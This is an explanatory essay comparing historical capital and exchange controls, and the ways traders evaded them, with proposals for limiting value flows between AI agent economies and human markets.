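# Capital controls as a precedent for limiting value flows between AI agent economies and human markets

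## What is a capital control, and why compare an AI agent economy with a country that has one?

A capital control is a rule, tax or ban that limits the movement of money or assets into or out of a country. Governments first used capital controls on a large scale during the First World War, relaxed them in the 1920s, brought them back after the crash of 1929 and kept them as an ordinary policy tool for decades after 1945. Most rich countries dropped theirs between the 1970s and the early 1990s. Many developing countries kept some, and governments have returned to them in later financial crises, including Malaysia's in 1998 and Iceland's in 2008. Throughout, people who wanted to move money have looked for ways around the rules, and officials have had to decide how much effort to spend on stopping them.

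In *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider keeping the markets in which AI agents trade with one another partly separate from the economy in which people earn and spend. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions for a person or firm, such as booking, buying or negotiating, with little supervision. The proposed separation would be similar to a country's border. To compare the two, it helps to know what capital controls act on and why governments want them.

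### Paying for goods and paying for assets

Economists sort a country's dealings with the rest of the world into two accounts. The current account covers payments for goods, services and income, such as the price of a shipload of soybeans, a hotel bill or the interest on a foreign loan. The capital account covers loans and the purchase and sale of assets such as shares, land, factories and bank deposits. (Statisticians now file most of these under a "financial account", but policy discussions still use the older name.) The two accounts are linked because a country that buys $100 billion of goods and services abroad and earns only $80 billion has to find the other $20 billion by borrowing from foreigners, selling them assets or running down its foreign currency reserves.

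Convertibility is the right to exchange one currency for another, and a government can grant it in full or only for stated purposes. Governments commonly grant it for the current account only. Residents may buy foreign currency to pay for imports, and foreigners may convert local currency they earned through trade and take it home, but no one has the right to exchange money to buy assets.

International law makes the same division. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) came out of a 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and nearly every country now belongs to it. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* list among its purposes a system of payments for current transactions and an end to exchange restrictions that hamper trade. Members need the IMF's prior approval to restrict current payments. But they may regulate capital movements for any reason without approval,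 as the IMF's *Controls on Capital Transfers* (1956) confirmed, provided that they do not restrict current payments or unduly delay the settlement of commitments.

Current payments are hard to tell apart from capital transfers. The Articles define current payments by their purpose, as payments "not for the purpose of transferring capital", including payments due in connection with trade and services, normal short-term bank credit, interest and investment income, loan repayments "of moderate amount" and moderate sums sent to support a family. Economists sometimes count loan repayments as capital, so the legal and statistical definitions differ. The same thousand dollars, sent through the same bank to the same place, may be current or capital depending on what the sender wants it for. An official can read the sender's papers but cannot directly see the sender's purpose. Trade misinvoicing,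 which means misstating the price, quantity or existence of traded goods so that money can move with the payment, exploits this gap.

The paperwork is usually checked where currency is exchanged. An exchange control is a rule on who may buy or sell foreign currency, at what rate and for what purpose. Governments often use exchange controls to enforce capital controls, because an investor usually needs foreign currency to buy a foreign asset, and the bank that sells the currency can ask to see an invoice. A conversion point is a place where one side's money is exchanged for the other's and where someone can apply a rule.

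The IMF's legal paper *The International Monetary Fund and Current Account Convertibility* describes how the Fund's lawyers have decided, case by case, when official checks on payments obstruct the trade they are meant to allow. Requiring documents to show that a payment is genuine is an exchange control but not a restriction. It becomes a restriction if the checks cause undue delay, or if a ceiling or an official's refusal keeps the buyer from getting the full amount. When one member banned its residents from using credit cards abroad, the Fund did not object, because travellers could still use banknotes and travellers' cheques. A fixed allowance of foreign currency for tourists did count as a restriction. It would have been acceptable if officials had approved every genuine request above the allowance and the government had told the public so. Without that publicity, the paper notes, the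 limit itself discourages people from asking for more.

### Inflows, outflows, levies and limits

Governments control outflows when they want to keep savings and foreign reserves at home, typically because people expect the currency to fall. They control inflows when foreign money arrives faster than the economy can use it. Such money pushes up the currency and asset prices, and it may leave as fast as it came.

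A control on inflows or outflows can be a levy, which makes moving capital across the border more expensive, or a limit, which caps or bans the movement. Germany imposed a levy on outflows in 1931, a "flight tax" on wealthy residents who took their capital abroad. The Nazi government later used it to strip fleeing Jews of their property. In September 1998, Malaysia limited outflows of portfolio investment, meaning holdings of shares and bonds. In 2009, as foreign money poured in, Brazil taxed foreigners' purchases of financial assets and Taiwan restricted foreign investors' access to certain bank deposits.

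A levy and a limit behave differently once moving value across the boundary becomes profitable, though they may seem to do the same job.

### The trilemma, with numbers

The standard explanation of why a government would want capital controls at all is the Mundell-Fleming trilemma, which takes its name from the economists Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming. A country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy all at once. (*Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on crypto-asset markets, cites it in these terms as a classical impossibility result.)

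Suppose a country's currency, the crown, has a fixed price of ten to the dollar. The central bank maintains this peg by promising to buy and sell dollars at that rate. The economy is weak, so the bank holds the interest rate at 3% to encourage borrowing, while dollars earn 6% abroad. A saver who keeps 1,000 crowns at home has 1,030 after a year. If she instead changes them into 100 dollars, she earns 6 dollars and can change the 106 back into 1,060 crowns. As long as the peg holds, she earns the extra 30 crowns without exchange-rate risk. Someone with no savings could borrow crowns at 3% and do the same.

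So savers exchange their crowns for dollars at the central bank. Each dollar the bank sells removes ten crowns from the banking system, which makes crowns scarcer and raises the home interest rate. If the bank lends those crowns out again to hold the rate at 3%, savers use them to buy more dollars. Suppose the bank has 20 billion dollars in reserve and savers hold 1,000 billion crowns, worth 100 billion dollars. The reserve runs out once savers have exchanged a fifth of their crowns.

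The central bank can end the drain by raising its rate to 6%, but that rate was set for another country's economy and is too high for its own weak one. It can abandon the peg, and the crown will then fall until savers expect it to recover by enough to make up the difference in interest. If they expect it to be back at ten to the dollar in a year, it will fall to about 10.29 today (10 × 1.06 ÷ 1.03). Or the bank can keep both the peg and the 3% rate by stopping savers from buying dollars freely, which is a capital control.

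The 3% and the 6% now both apply, on opposite sides of a border. The difference in price or return between the two sides is the spread, which is what someone gains by getting across. A control has no effect when returns are equal. When it binds, meaning that it stops people from doing what they otherwise would, it creates a spread or keeps one open, and this gives people a motive to evade it.

A levy works by offsetting the spread. In the example, a tax of about 2.8% on each purchase of dollars cancels the gain from keeping money abroad for a year. But the saver pays the tax once, while the interest keeps building up. Deterring her from a five-year investment would take a tax of about 13.4%, while 0.24% would be enough for one month. A one-off levy therefore deters short investments far more than long ones. The trilemma rules out having all three things in full, but the same arithmetic allows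 mixtures. A small levy lets the central bank keep a small gap between its own rate and the world's.

A limit on how much money can be moved does not reduce the gain from moving it. Someone with permission to move 1,000 crowns still gains 30 a year, so the permission is worth money. The permit holder keeps that gain, whereas a levy would send some of it to the treasury. Everyone without a permit has a reason to find another route. Value that crosses a controlled boundary despite the rules is called leakage.

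Interest rates are rarely the biggest part of the spread. Suppose savers expect the peg to break within the year and a dollar to cost 12 crowns after that. The 106 dollars would then be worth 1,272 crowns, against 1,030 from saving at home. The expected gain from moving money abroad rises from 30 crowns to 242, about eight times as much, though neither interest rate has changed. A control comes under the heaviest pressure when people doubt the currency, which is also when a government that wants to keep its peg most needs the control to work.

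### A border around AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues define a sandbox economy as "a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another". In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One assistant gives way, and in return the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The first assistant later spends that money on something its user cares about more.

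"Virtual Agent Economies" classifies AI agent economies, which it calls sandbox economies, by origin and permeability. The origin is intentional if someone builds the markets on purpose, for instance to experiment safely, and spontaneous if the markets grow up because many people have started using agents. Permeability is the extent to which the sandbox and the human economy can influence each other. A spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy. The paper forecasts something close to this, vast and probably permeable, unless people act to change course. Permeability results from many people's choices, so changing it requires those people to coordinate, whereas a country with capital controls has a government to impose them.

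They want insulation mainly to prevent contagion, in which a crisis among agents sets off a crisis among people. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a human to supervise as they happen. Their precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes, for which automated trading programs are usually blamed. They warn that a similar crash in a permeable sandbox could spill over and cause widespread financial harm. The episode is better evidence that such a crash can be fast than that it can spread, since most prices recovered the same day. They also have other concerns about permeability. In a permeable sandbox, fraud between agents costs people real money, and agents may take over human jobs, which a rule about money would not prevent.

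One way to lower permeability, they suggest, is an agent currency, which AI agents would use among themselves. It would partly insulate everything else from the agents' rapid dealings. People could still convert between it and ordinary money, either to buy their agents a budget of computing power or to turn the agents' earnings into a budget for action in the world. Rules would have to keep these exchanges from undermining the currency's purpose or making the boundary more permeable than its designers intended, and humans might oversee some of the exchanges.

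Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues imagine giving every user the same starting amount of agent currency, so that their agents can bid for shared resources on equal terms. Without insulation from the human economy, rich users could buy more of the currency with dollars, and that equality would soon disappear.

An agent currency would also face the trilemma if its issuer fixed its price. Tomašev and colleagues do not specify an exchange rate. Suppose an operator promises that one credit will always fetch one cent, lets anyone cash credits in, and issues extra credits to reward agents for work on some public goal. The owners of those agents will cash the credits in. The operator will then be in the same position as the central bank with the crowns, and its dollars will run out unless it issues fewer credits, drops the fixed price or restricts the exchange.

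Sealing the boundary would avoid all of this, but the paper rejects that option because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money, for example to book a hotel room for someone's holiday.

With this concession, sandbox designers face the problem exchange authorities have long had of letting useful trade through while holding back other flows. The hotel booking and the purchase of computing power correspond to the current account. A rush to turn agent currency into dollars at the first sign of trouble corresponds to capital flight. Both would pass through the same conversion point, so a person checking the exchange would again have to judge what a payment was for.

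Others have begun to suggest rules for that point. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, lists possible measures that include compulsory registration of wallets controlled by agents and caps on the volume or value passing through them. A cap is a limit in the sense used above. Registration used only for monitoring is closer to what the Fund's lawyers would call a control without a restriction.

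Tomašev and colleagues do not discuss capital controls, exchange controls or the Bretton Woods system. Their precedents are high-frequency trading and community currencies, the local monies that towns and associations issue to encourage trade among their members. They come closest to the subject when they mention a design principle that would forbid exchanging a community currency for any other, and a milder version that would allow exchange up to "a fairly low limit". They do not say how low the limit should be, who would enforce it, or what people would do when they wanted to exchange more.

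## How did the Bretton Woods controls work, and why did they wear away?

John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury, and Harry Dexter White, a US Treasury official, did the most to design the post-war monetary system, and both expected capital controls to be a permanent part of it. In the 1930s they had watched short-term money rush from country to country while governments devalued, rationed foreign currency and put up tariffs. Each drafted a plan for an international monetary institution, and both plans became public in April 1943 (Riddle 1943, *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*). According to *What's In a Name?*, an IMF working paper on the history of capital controls (Ghosh and Qureshi 2016), they concluded from the 1930s that free movement of capital would sooner or later wreck free trade, and of the two they preferred free trade.

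### Control at both ends

Keynes (1942), in *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, argued that no country could safely let funds leave for political reasons, to escape tax or because their owner expected to become a refugee. He thought receiving such funds was also unsafe, because a country could not use them for lasting investment. But controlling capital would probably require putting every foreign payment through exchange control, even if a general licence then allowed all trade payments. He added that a government acting alone would find it harder to enforce the controls, "especially in the absence of a postal censorship".

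His remedy was control "at both ends", by the country the money leaves and the country it reaches. Suppose a London merchant wants to move £10,000 into a New York account against British rules. If only Britain checks, he has to get past British officials once, and after that they cannot see the account. But the New York bank knows whose money it holds. If American law obliged the bank to ask for a British permit or report the account to London, the merchant could not safely put the money there.

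Keynes's paper let each state decide whether and how to control capital, except that the new institution could require a heavily overdrawn member to restrict outflows. According to Ghosh and Qureshi, the early drafts obliged members to help enforce one another's controls, but negotiators weakened the text after New York bankers intervened. The Articles that delegates agreed in July 1944 let members control capital (Article VI, section 3) and protected current payments (Article VIII, section 2). Members "may, by mutual accord, cooperate" on enforcement, but their only firm duty was that their courts must not enforce currency contracts that broke another member's exchange control rules. A New York dealer who bought sterling in breach of British rules could not sue if the seller failed to deliver, but he had committed no offence in the United States.

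The United States received most of the flight capital but declined to cooperate with foreign controls. Cooperating would have meant telling foreign governments what their citizens owned in America. John Snyder, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in 1948 that controlling inflows would "do maximum violence to our position as a world financial center". Yet in 1949 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve helped the Bank of England by cracking down on illegal sterling dealings in New York, so they were able to help enforce foreign controls when they wanted to. In *Controlling Capital Flows “At Both Ends”*, Helleiner (2015) calls the idea of controlling capital in both the sending and receiving countries neglected and argues that it is relevant again. Ghosh and Qureshi cite later research, some of it Ghosh's own, which found that controls at both ends work better than controls at one.

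Without that help, each government had to distinguish current payments from capital transfers on its own. People could disguise capital as trade with false invoices, but they could also move it with genuine ones. An importer who pays three months early has in effect lent his supplier money for three months. The payment counts as current even though it includes a loan, which is capital, and no document records the two separately.

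### Who had to ask whom

Britain ran the most elaborate of the Western systems that tried to enforce this division. It began at the outbreak of war in 1939 and lasted forty years. The Exchange Control Act 1947 gave the powers to the Treasury, which delegated administration to the Bank of England. The Bank let commercial banks approve everyday payments to avoid delaying trade. Stockbrokers and solicitors could handle securities, and travel agents could supply holiday money.

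The barrier enclosed the whole sterling area, a group of mostly Commonwealth countries that kept their reserves in pounds and agreed to run similar controls. Money moved freely from Britain to the other members, and each member controlled flows between itself and countries outside the area. The other members gave Britain something like the cooperation Keynes had wanted from the United States.

The Bank of England's *The U.K. exchange control*, written while the controls were in force, describes how officials checked payments against shipments. During the war an importer needed a Board of Trade licence before his bank would release the currency. If he paid before the goods arrived, one copy of his application went to Customs, where officials later matched it with a second copy and the record of the goods' entry. An exporter gave Customs a form when the goods left, and his bank then certified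 a duplicate to show how the buyer had paid, normally within six months. These checks let officials catch an importer who paid for goods that never came, or an exporter who left his earnings abroad. According to a wartime history in the Bank of England's archive, the Treasury at first avoided the export check for fear of American resentment, and a considerable amount escaped.

Private savers faced tighter rules. They had to offer their gold and their most useful foreign currencies to the Treasury at the official rate, and register foreign securities payable in those currencies. The registration covered some 20,000 securities and took more than a million forms. From November 1945 an adult could buy £100 of foreign currency a year for travel. The government cut the allowance to zero from October 1947 to May 1948, set it at £25 in 1952, removed the limit in 1959 and reimposed one in 1966 with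 a waiver from the IMF. An emigrating family could at first take £5,000, in instalments over four years.

A British resident who wanted American shares could not buy dollars from the reserves and had to buy them from another resident who was selling foreign securities. Officials came to call this the investment currency market. Buyers competed for a fixed pool, so they paid a premium over the official rate, about 3% in May 1962. In 1965 the government began to shrink the pool by making sellers exchange a quarter of their proceeds at the official rate, with no premium.

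Britain's exchange controls covered every foreign payment with a small official staff because commercial banks did most of the checking. The official figures, reported in Hansard, the record of Parliament, leave out the banks' own staff. In 1947 ministers expected to need only about a dozen more officials to examine the post (Hansard, 1947). The Bank of England had about 1,500 staff on exchange control in 1949 (Hansard, 1949). By March 1979 it had 798, and the Treasury had another 24 (Hansard, 1979), of whom seven were enforcement officers. The Bank's expenses for the year were £13 million (Hansard, *Exchange Control*, July 1979).

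### The failure of 1947

The first large test of the controls came from a condition of an American loan. Britain had promised that, by July 1947, foreigners who earned sterling through trade could spend it on current payments anywhere in the world. The Bank of England set up "transferable accounts" for countries that agreed to transfer sterling only for current payments, and seventeen had joined by July. Sterling in these accounts could move to American accounts, whose holders could exchange it for dollars from Britain's reserves.

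Almost every country was short of dollars, and holders of sterling converted it as fast as they could. The government withdrew the right to convert in August, within six weeks. The Bank's history attributes the run to this shortage. If that is right, even separating current from capital payments perfectly would not have saved the reserves, because demand for American goods alone was enough to drain them.

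Traders who could not exchange sterling for dollars directly also found a profitable way to do it through commodities. For example, a foreign merchant might have £1,000 that he cannot exchange for dollars, when the official rate is roughly four dollars to the pound. He buys rubber from a sterling area country and resells it in America at a tenth below the market price, for $3,600. He spends the dollars on American goods scarce enough in his own country to sell for the equivalent of £1,200. He ends up £200 ahead despite losing £100 on the rubber. The sterling area has shipped rubber that could have earned it $4,000 and has received only its own currency in return.

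The Bank called such deals "cheap sterling". It narrowed the definition of a current transaction so that transferable sterling could pay only for goods and services that originated in the recipient's country, which curbed the practice somewhat. The deals became troublesome again after a relaxation in 1954, so from February 1955 the Bank bought transferable sterling in New York and Zurich to hold its price a fraction below the official rate. This removed nearly all the discount that had made the deals profitable. But the Bank was now standing ready to buy sterling for dollars, which made sterling convertible in practice, and in December 1958 the government made foreigners' sterling officially convertible. Britain had suppressed this leakage by giving up most of what the control protected. In 1961 it accepted the Article VIII obligations, which left restrictions mainly on residents' capital.

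### Leads and lags

As governments freed current-account payments, traders had more scope to move money across borders by changing when they paid and collected bills. Those who expect a devaluation pay foreign bills early (they "lead") and leave foreign earnings abroad for longer (they "lag"). In November 1967 the British government devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40. An importer who owed $2.8 million could have settled for £1 million just before the devaluation but would have needed about £1,167,000 just after. Borrowing the £1 million at 6% to pay a month early would have cost £5,000, so the saving from one devaluation would have covered the cost of more than 30 such loans.

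Changes in payment timing have a large effect on reserves because trade is large. Suppose the country that issues the crown, the invented currency whose central bank holds 20 billion dollars, imports 120 billion dollars of goods a year and exports the same amount. In an ordinary month, exporters bring the bank 10 billion dollars and importers take 10 billion out. If importers pay next month's bills along with this month's, they take out 20 billion. If exporters also leave that month's receipts abroad, nothing comes in, and the bank loses its whole reserve in a month without anyone falsifying an invoice.

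In July 1965, after noticing that importers were paying earlier than they used to, British officials stopped allowing payment before the supplier had the goods ready to send. That ruled out the earliest payments, but an importer who normally took three months' credit could still legally pay as soon as his goods were ready. To go further, officials would have had to fix the credit terms of every contract, which would have interfered with the trade they were trying to leave alone.

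### A tax in New York and a market in London

The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?* explains that by then Americans were spending and investing more abroad than they earned there, and European governments were exchanging their surplus dollars for American gold. In 1963 the Kennedy administration announced the Interest Equalization Tax, a levy on Americans who bought long-term securities from foreigners. The rate on a bond rose with the years left until it matured, so the tax could offset higher interest earned over many years better than a flat charge would.

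Suppose a Norwegian shipping company wants to borrow $10 million for ten years. Before the tax, New York investors will lend at 5%, or $500,000 a year in interest. A group of London banks could sell the same dollar bonds to European savers at 5.5%, or $550,000 a year, so the company borrows in New York. The tax then costs American investors the equivalent of one percentage point a year. To keep earning 5%, they ask the company for 6%, or $600,000 a year. London is now $50,000 a year cheaper, solely because of the tax.

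The dollars don't have to leave America. A Belgian saver buys the bond with dollars her bank holds for her in a New York account, and the payment moves them to an account held for the Norwegians. The loan's arrangement, fees and legal home move to London. The US Treasury collects no tax, but it still achieves part of its aim because no American has lent the money.

It is harder to say how much this helped the balance of payments. Byers and Ferry, in *US Capital Flow Management in the 1960s*, credit the tax with reducing outflows, though their article supports a new charge on capital flows. Americans had other ways to lend abroad, such as making short-term deposits in London that a bank could then lend out. After the tax, Washington also limited foreign lending by banks and direct investment abroad by companies. A study of offshore currency markets by the Economic Council of Canada (1977)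 treats these programmes and two older banking rules as the legislative background to the markets' growth.

The older rules affected the Eurodollar market, in which banks outside the United States take deposits and make loans in dollars. Regulation Q capped the interest that American banks could pay on deposits, so when market rates rose above the cap, depositors could earn more in London. Reserve requirements made American banks keep part of each deposit idle. If that part is a tenth and the depositor wants 5%, a New York bank has to charge 5.56% on the remaining nine-tenths to break even, while a London bank that can lend the whole deposit breaks even at 5%. Each rule created a gap between dollar interest rates in New York and London, and the tax added another.

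The offshore dollar market was already growing in the 1950s, so the tax cannot have created it. The historian Catherine Schenk, cited by Ghosh and Qureshi, found that a gap in Britain's own controls, which left forward currency deals open to banks, helped it start. The Bank for International Settlements measured the market's net size by the dollars that banks in eight European countries owed to nonbank residents and to anyone outside those countries. Using the bank's reports, the St. Louis Fed (2022) charts the market's growth from 1964 to 1969, while the tax was in force. Washington ended the tax in January 1974, but the market stayed offshore, where it now had its own banks, lawyers and customers. That May, in a speech reproduced by the SEC Historical Society, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked back on a securities market whose resources had been "frozen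 inside its borders".

### Why governments gave the controls up

The controls seem to have worn away both because they became harder to enforce and because governments needed them less. Trade grew, and so did multinational companies, which could move money across borders by choosing when one subsidiary paid another. Ghosh and Qureshi report the argument that governments found it increasingly hard to restrict capital without also hurting trade. The major currencies began to float in 1973, and under the trilemma a government with no peg to defend has less need of capital controls.

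Britain fits this account badly. The pound had been floating for years when a Labour government tightened the controls during the 1976 currency crisis. There is also evidence that the controls still had force at the end. In briefing notes, HM Treasury (1979) prepared ministers for complaints from investors whose foreign securities would lose the investment currency premium when the controls were abolished. People pay such a premium only when they cannot buy the currency in the ordinary way. The Treasury offered no compensation and called the losses an inevitable consequence of removing the restrictions.

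Ikemoto's *Re-examining the removal of exchange control by the Thatcher government in 1979* reconstructs the decision from Treasury and Bank of England files. On the eve of the May 1979 election, Treasury officials proposed only minor relaxations. Geoffrey Howe, the new Conservative chancellor, disliked the controls on principle. North Sea oil was pushing the pound up, so he could let capital out with less fear of weakening it. Margaret Thatcher was more hesitant than the ministers around her and worried about an uncontrollable outflow, but they persuaded her on 17 October. Six days later Howe announced the end of all the controls except those enforcing sanctions on Rhodesia. He later wrote that it was the only economic decision that had made him lose a night's sleep.

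The political scientist Eric Helleiner argues more generally in *States and the Reemergence of Global Finance* (1994) that governments' choices drove financial liberalisation far more than technology or economic pressure did. The United States, for example, refused to police inflows after 1945. Britain tolerated the Eurodollar market, since the Bank of England and the Treasury knew about the gap in their rules and left it open. Governments also turned down proposals in the early 1970s to regulate the offshore markets.

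Rivalry between financial centres explains why governments chose as they did. Ghosh and Qureshi quote a 1963 Bank of England report: "we cannot be international bankers and refuse to accept money". If London had turned the dollars away, another city would have earned the fees, and the same reasoning discouraged New York from helping other countries enforce their controls. Obstfeld, in *The Global Capital Market Reconsidered*, counts special-interest politics among the reasons barriers came down after fixed exchange rates ended. Because rivalry works through governments, it supports Helleiner's account more than it competes with it.

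The evidence suggests that government choice, more than erosion, explains when controls ended, at least in Britain. Erosion still shaped the options, because each time traders found a way around the controls, officials had to decide whether to block it with another rule, and each new rule meant losing money, trade or votes. Governments willing to accept such losses have since kept controls or brought them back.

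The controls also depended on one another, which made it hard to remove only some of them. Howe had freed direct investment in July 1979, but officials still had to vet applications for it because someone could present a purchase of shares, which were still restricted, as the purchase of a business. When he freed shares too, the vetting had no purpose left, and the Treasury advised ministers that there was no way to cut the controls further and keep a consistent system. The government soon gave up a domestic rule as well, a scheme known as the corset that held down bank lending. Ikemoto found that officials had warned, before exchange controls were abolished, that banks could escape the corset by moving business offshore. The Bank of England (1980) reported that the Governor had to approach the banks in November 1979 to guard against this.

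## How does money cross a controlled border disguised as trade?

British officials matched payments with shipments, so they could catch an importer who paid for goods that never arrived, but they were less likely to catch one who overpaid for goods that did. Suppose a machine costs $1 million and the supplier invoices the importer for $1.2 million. The importer's papers are in order, so the bank sells him the $1.2 million. Customs officers find a machine in the crate, and the supplier holds the extra $200,000 for him in an account abroad. The importer has bought a foreign asset with currency that the government released for a current payment.

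Trade misinvoicing of this kind usually needs a cooperative partner on the other side of the border, often a company with the same owner. It is also easier with a custom-built machine than with wheat, because wheat has a published price that officials can check.

### Four ways to misstate an invoice

A trader can overstate or understate the value of either exports or imports. Overstating imports moves money out, as in the machine example. Understating exports does too: a firm that sells goods for $1 million but declares $800,000 brings home only $800,000, and the buyer pays the other $200,000 into a foreign account. Overstating exports brings money in, because the exporter can receive more than the goods are worth and declare it all as payment for them. Understating imports also brings money in, though less visibly. The importer sends abroad less than the goods cost and pays the difference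 with money he already holds there, so that money enters the country as goods.

| False entry | Which way money moves | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Exports overstated | In | To claim export subsidies or tax rebates |
| Exports understated | Out | To escape export taxes or limits |
| Imports overstated | Out | To reduce taxable profit |
| Imports understated | In | To pay less customs duty |

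The reasons in the last column complicate every attempt to measure the capital flows. *Trade Misinvoicing* (Nitsch, 2016), a survey, describes frauds that had little to do with capital controls. In the early 1980s Turkey offered exporters tax rebates and subsidised credit, and some firms declared exports that never took place. Importers in Madagascar passed off taxed goods as fertiliser, books or cereals, which were exempt, so the country's recorded imports of those goods far exceeded the exports its partners recorded. Nitsch concludes that the extent to which traders misstate invoices to move capital is unknown.

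Taxes can also discourage capital flight. If the machine carries a 10% import duty, overstating its price by $200,000 costs the importer another $20,000, so he gains only if having the currency abroad is worth a premium of more than 10% to him. Importers therefore tend to overstate prices on goods with little or no tariff.

### How much is worth disguising

A simple illustrative model shows what determines how much money a firm disguises as trade. The firm has honest trade worth T a year and disguises a further amount m. It gains the spread s on each disguised dollar it gets across the border, and it bears an expected cost of c·m²/(2T) from fees to its partners and the risk of a penalty. Here c measures how strictly officials enforce the rules. The cost rises with the square of m because each extra false dollar stands out more against the firm's real business, and it falls as T rises because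 false trade is easier to hide in a larger business.

The firm's net gain is s·m − c·m²/(2T). It adds false trade until the cost of one more dollar, c·m/T, equals the spread, s, so it chooses m = sT/c.

Suppose honest trade T is $100 million, the spread s is 2% and the strictness of enforcement c is 0.2. The firm disguises $10 million, earns $200,000 on it and expects $100,000 in costs, for a net gain of $100,000. If the spread doubles to 4%, the firm disguises $20 million and its net gain quadruples to $400,000. If honest trade doubles instead, the firm also disguises $20 million, but its net gain only doubles to $200,000. In either case, officials can bring the disguised amount back to $10 million by making enforcement twice as strict, though stricter checks also burden honest traders.

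The crown country from the earlier examples trades $240 billion of goods a year. If every firm there disguised a tenth of its trade to send money out, $24 billion would leave in a year, more than the central bank's whole reserve. If fear of a devaluation raised the spread eightfold, as it did in those examples, leakage in the model would also rise eightfold, to four-fifths of honest trade. Firms could not plausibly hide that much, so the model is useful for small changes in the spread but not for a panic.

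The dependence on T is a problem for most governments, because they want trade to grow. Aizenman (2006), in *On the hidden links between financial and trade opening*, models a developing country whose government finds ordinary taxes expensive to collect. It uses capital controls to keep savings at home at low interest rates, so that it can borrow cheaply. This policy, called financial repression, is in effect a hidden tax on savers, who try to escape it through false invoices. Aizenman assumes that the government must raise its spending on enforcement in proportion to trade to keep a given spread. (The same holds in the illustration above, where doubling T leaves m unchanged only if c doubles too.) As trade grows, the hidden tax costs more to collect, and the government does best to accept a smaller spread. Opening to trade therefore pushes a country towards opening to capital, even if its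 government intended only to open to trade.

Aizenman compared changes in trade and in private capital flows from one five-year period to the next between 1969 and 1998. When a developing country's trade rose by 10% of GDP, its capital flows rose by 2.6% of GDP on average, or by only 0.7% when small islands and the most open economies were excluded. He called these results suggestive and cautioned that his measure covers recorded capital flows, while money moved under a false invoice is recorded as trade. The link could come from ordinary trade credit, which grows legally with trade.

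In *Endogenous Financial and Trade Openness*, Aizenman and Ilan Noy found that legal restrictions on capital had only a weak effect on how much capital moved, while legal restrictions on current payments reduced trade substantially. We would expect this pattern if capital can pass as trade, but it does not show which route the capital took.

### One currency with two prices

China provides a better test. It has strict capital controls and an enormous volume of trade, and since late 2010 its currency, the renminbi (counted in yuan), has had two markets. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, closely regulates the mainland market, while the renminbi trades fairly freely in Hong Kong. The spread between the two prices is public, whereas in most countries with capital controls, researchers have no reliable free-market price to compare with the official one.

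*Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion* (Liu, Sheng and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which a dollar costs 6.8 yuan on the mainland and 6.9 in Hong Kong. A mainland firm overstates its imports from Hong Kong, which lets it buy an extra million dollars for 6.8 million yuan. Its Hong Kong partner sells the dollars for 6.9 million yuan and sends the yuan back as payment for the mainland firm's overstated exports. The two firms gain 100,000 yuan, or about 1.5%, before costs. When the dollar is cheaper in Hong Kong, they can profit by reversing the trades.

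Firms overstate both imports and exports whichever direction the money circulates, so Liu, Sheng and Wang expected false trade to grow with the size of the spread, regardless of its sign. They compared the mainland's monthly figures for trade with Hong Kong against Hong Kong's figures for the same flows. The amount by which the mainland's figures exceeded Hong Kong's grew with the renminbi's premium in Hong Kong from 2011 to early 2014, when it was usually more expensive there, and with its discount between 2014 and 2016, when it was usually cheaper. Tariff evasion can hardly explain this pattern, because tariffs do not change from month to month. Honest traders also respond to the spread when they choose where to convert their earnings, but that choice does not change the value of the goods that customs officers record.

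A rise of one standard deviation in the spread went with a rise of about a third of a standard deviation in both the import and export gaps. Liu, Sheng and Wang estimate that the spread of about 1% in December 2015 induced $7.2 billion of fake trade, 15% of all trade between the two economies that month. In the model, a 1% spread and disguised trade of 15% imply a c of about 0.07, a third of the value assumed above. The true figure would be lower still, because each circuit takes two false declarations but earns the spread only once.

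Liu, Sheng and Wang also looked for signs of forgery in firms' customs records for 2015. In many collections of honest data, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who invent numbers seldom reproduce it. The study tested 21 broad groups of goods. Those that broke the pattern were mostly goods without a standard price, such as optical instruments, jewellery and works of art, while farm products, textiles and wood mostly fitted it. The trade gap followed the exchange-rate spread only in the groups that broke the pattern. Firms might falsify prices for many reasons, including tax, but few of those reasons would vary with the price of the renminbi in Hong Kong.

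### Goods that go out and come back

Capital can also cross with real goods and accurate prices. Between 2002 and 2017, about 8% of China's imports were goods that originated in China. Mainland firms sent goods to Hong Kong, and the same firms or others brought them back. These re-imports made China the fifth-largest source of its own imports, just ahead of Germany, and accounted for nearly 90% of the mainland's imports from Hong Kong.

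Much of this traffic has an ordinary purpose. A company with factories in Guangdong may sort and label everything at a warehouse in Hong Kong, including the goods it sells on the mainland. Some factories pay no duty on imported parts as long as they export everything they make, so their Chinese customers have to buy the goods back from abroad. But Liu, Tang and colleagues argue in *Currency Carry Trade by Trucks* (2022) that part of the traffic is a carry trade, borrowing in a currency with a low interest rate to lend in one with a high rate.

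In their example, a Hong Kong firm borrows $1 million for three months at 1.2% a year to buy goods from a mainland partner. The partner converts the payment into 6.5 million yuan and invests it at 5% a year. Three months later it has 6.58 million yuan, which buys $1.028 million because the yuan has risen. The partner then buys the goods back for $1.003 million, enough for the Hong Kong firm to repay the loan with interest. About $25,000 remains, an annual return of about 10% on borrowed money. If the exchange rate hadn't changed, the profit would have been about $9,500, so most of the gain came from a bet that the yuan would rise.

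The goods in this example really cross the border twice, and their prices need not be false. Customs officers on both sides have no reason to stop them, since re-importing is legal. The payments are illegal because of their purpose, which does not appear on any document.

Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence. A trader who wants only to move money would choose light, valuable goods to save on transport. The average re-import was worth $8.14 a kilo, against 63 cents for China's imports as a whole. Re-imports worth more than $500 a kilo rose and fell with the return on the carry trade, while those worth less than $10 a kilo did not.

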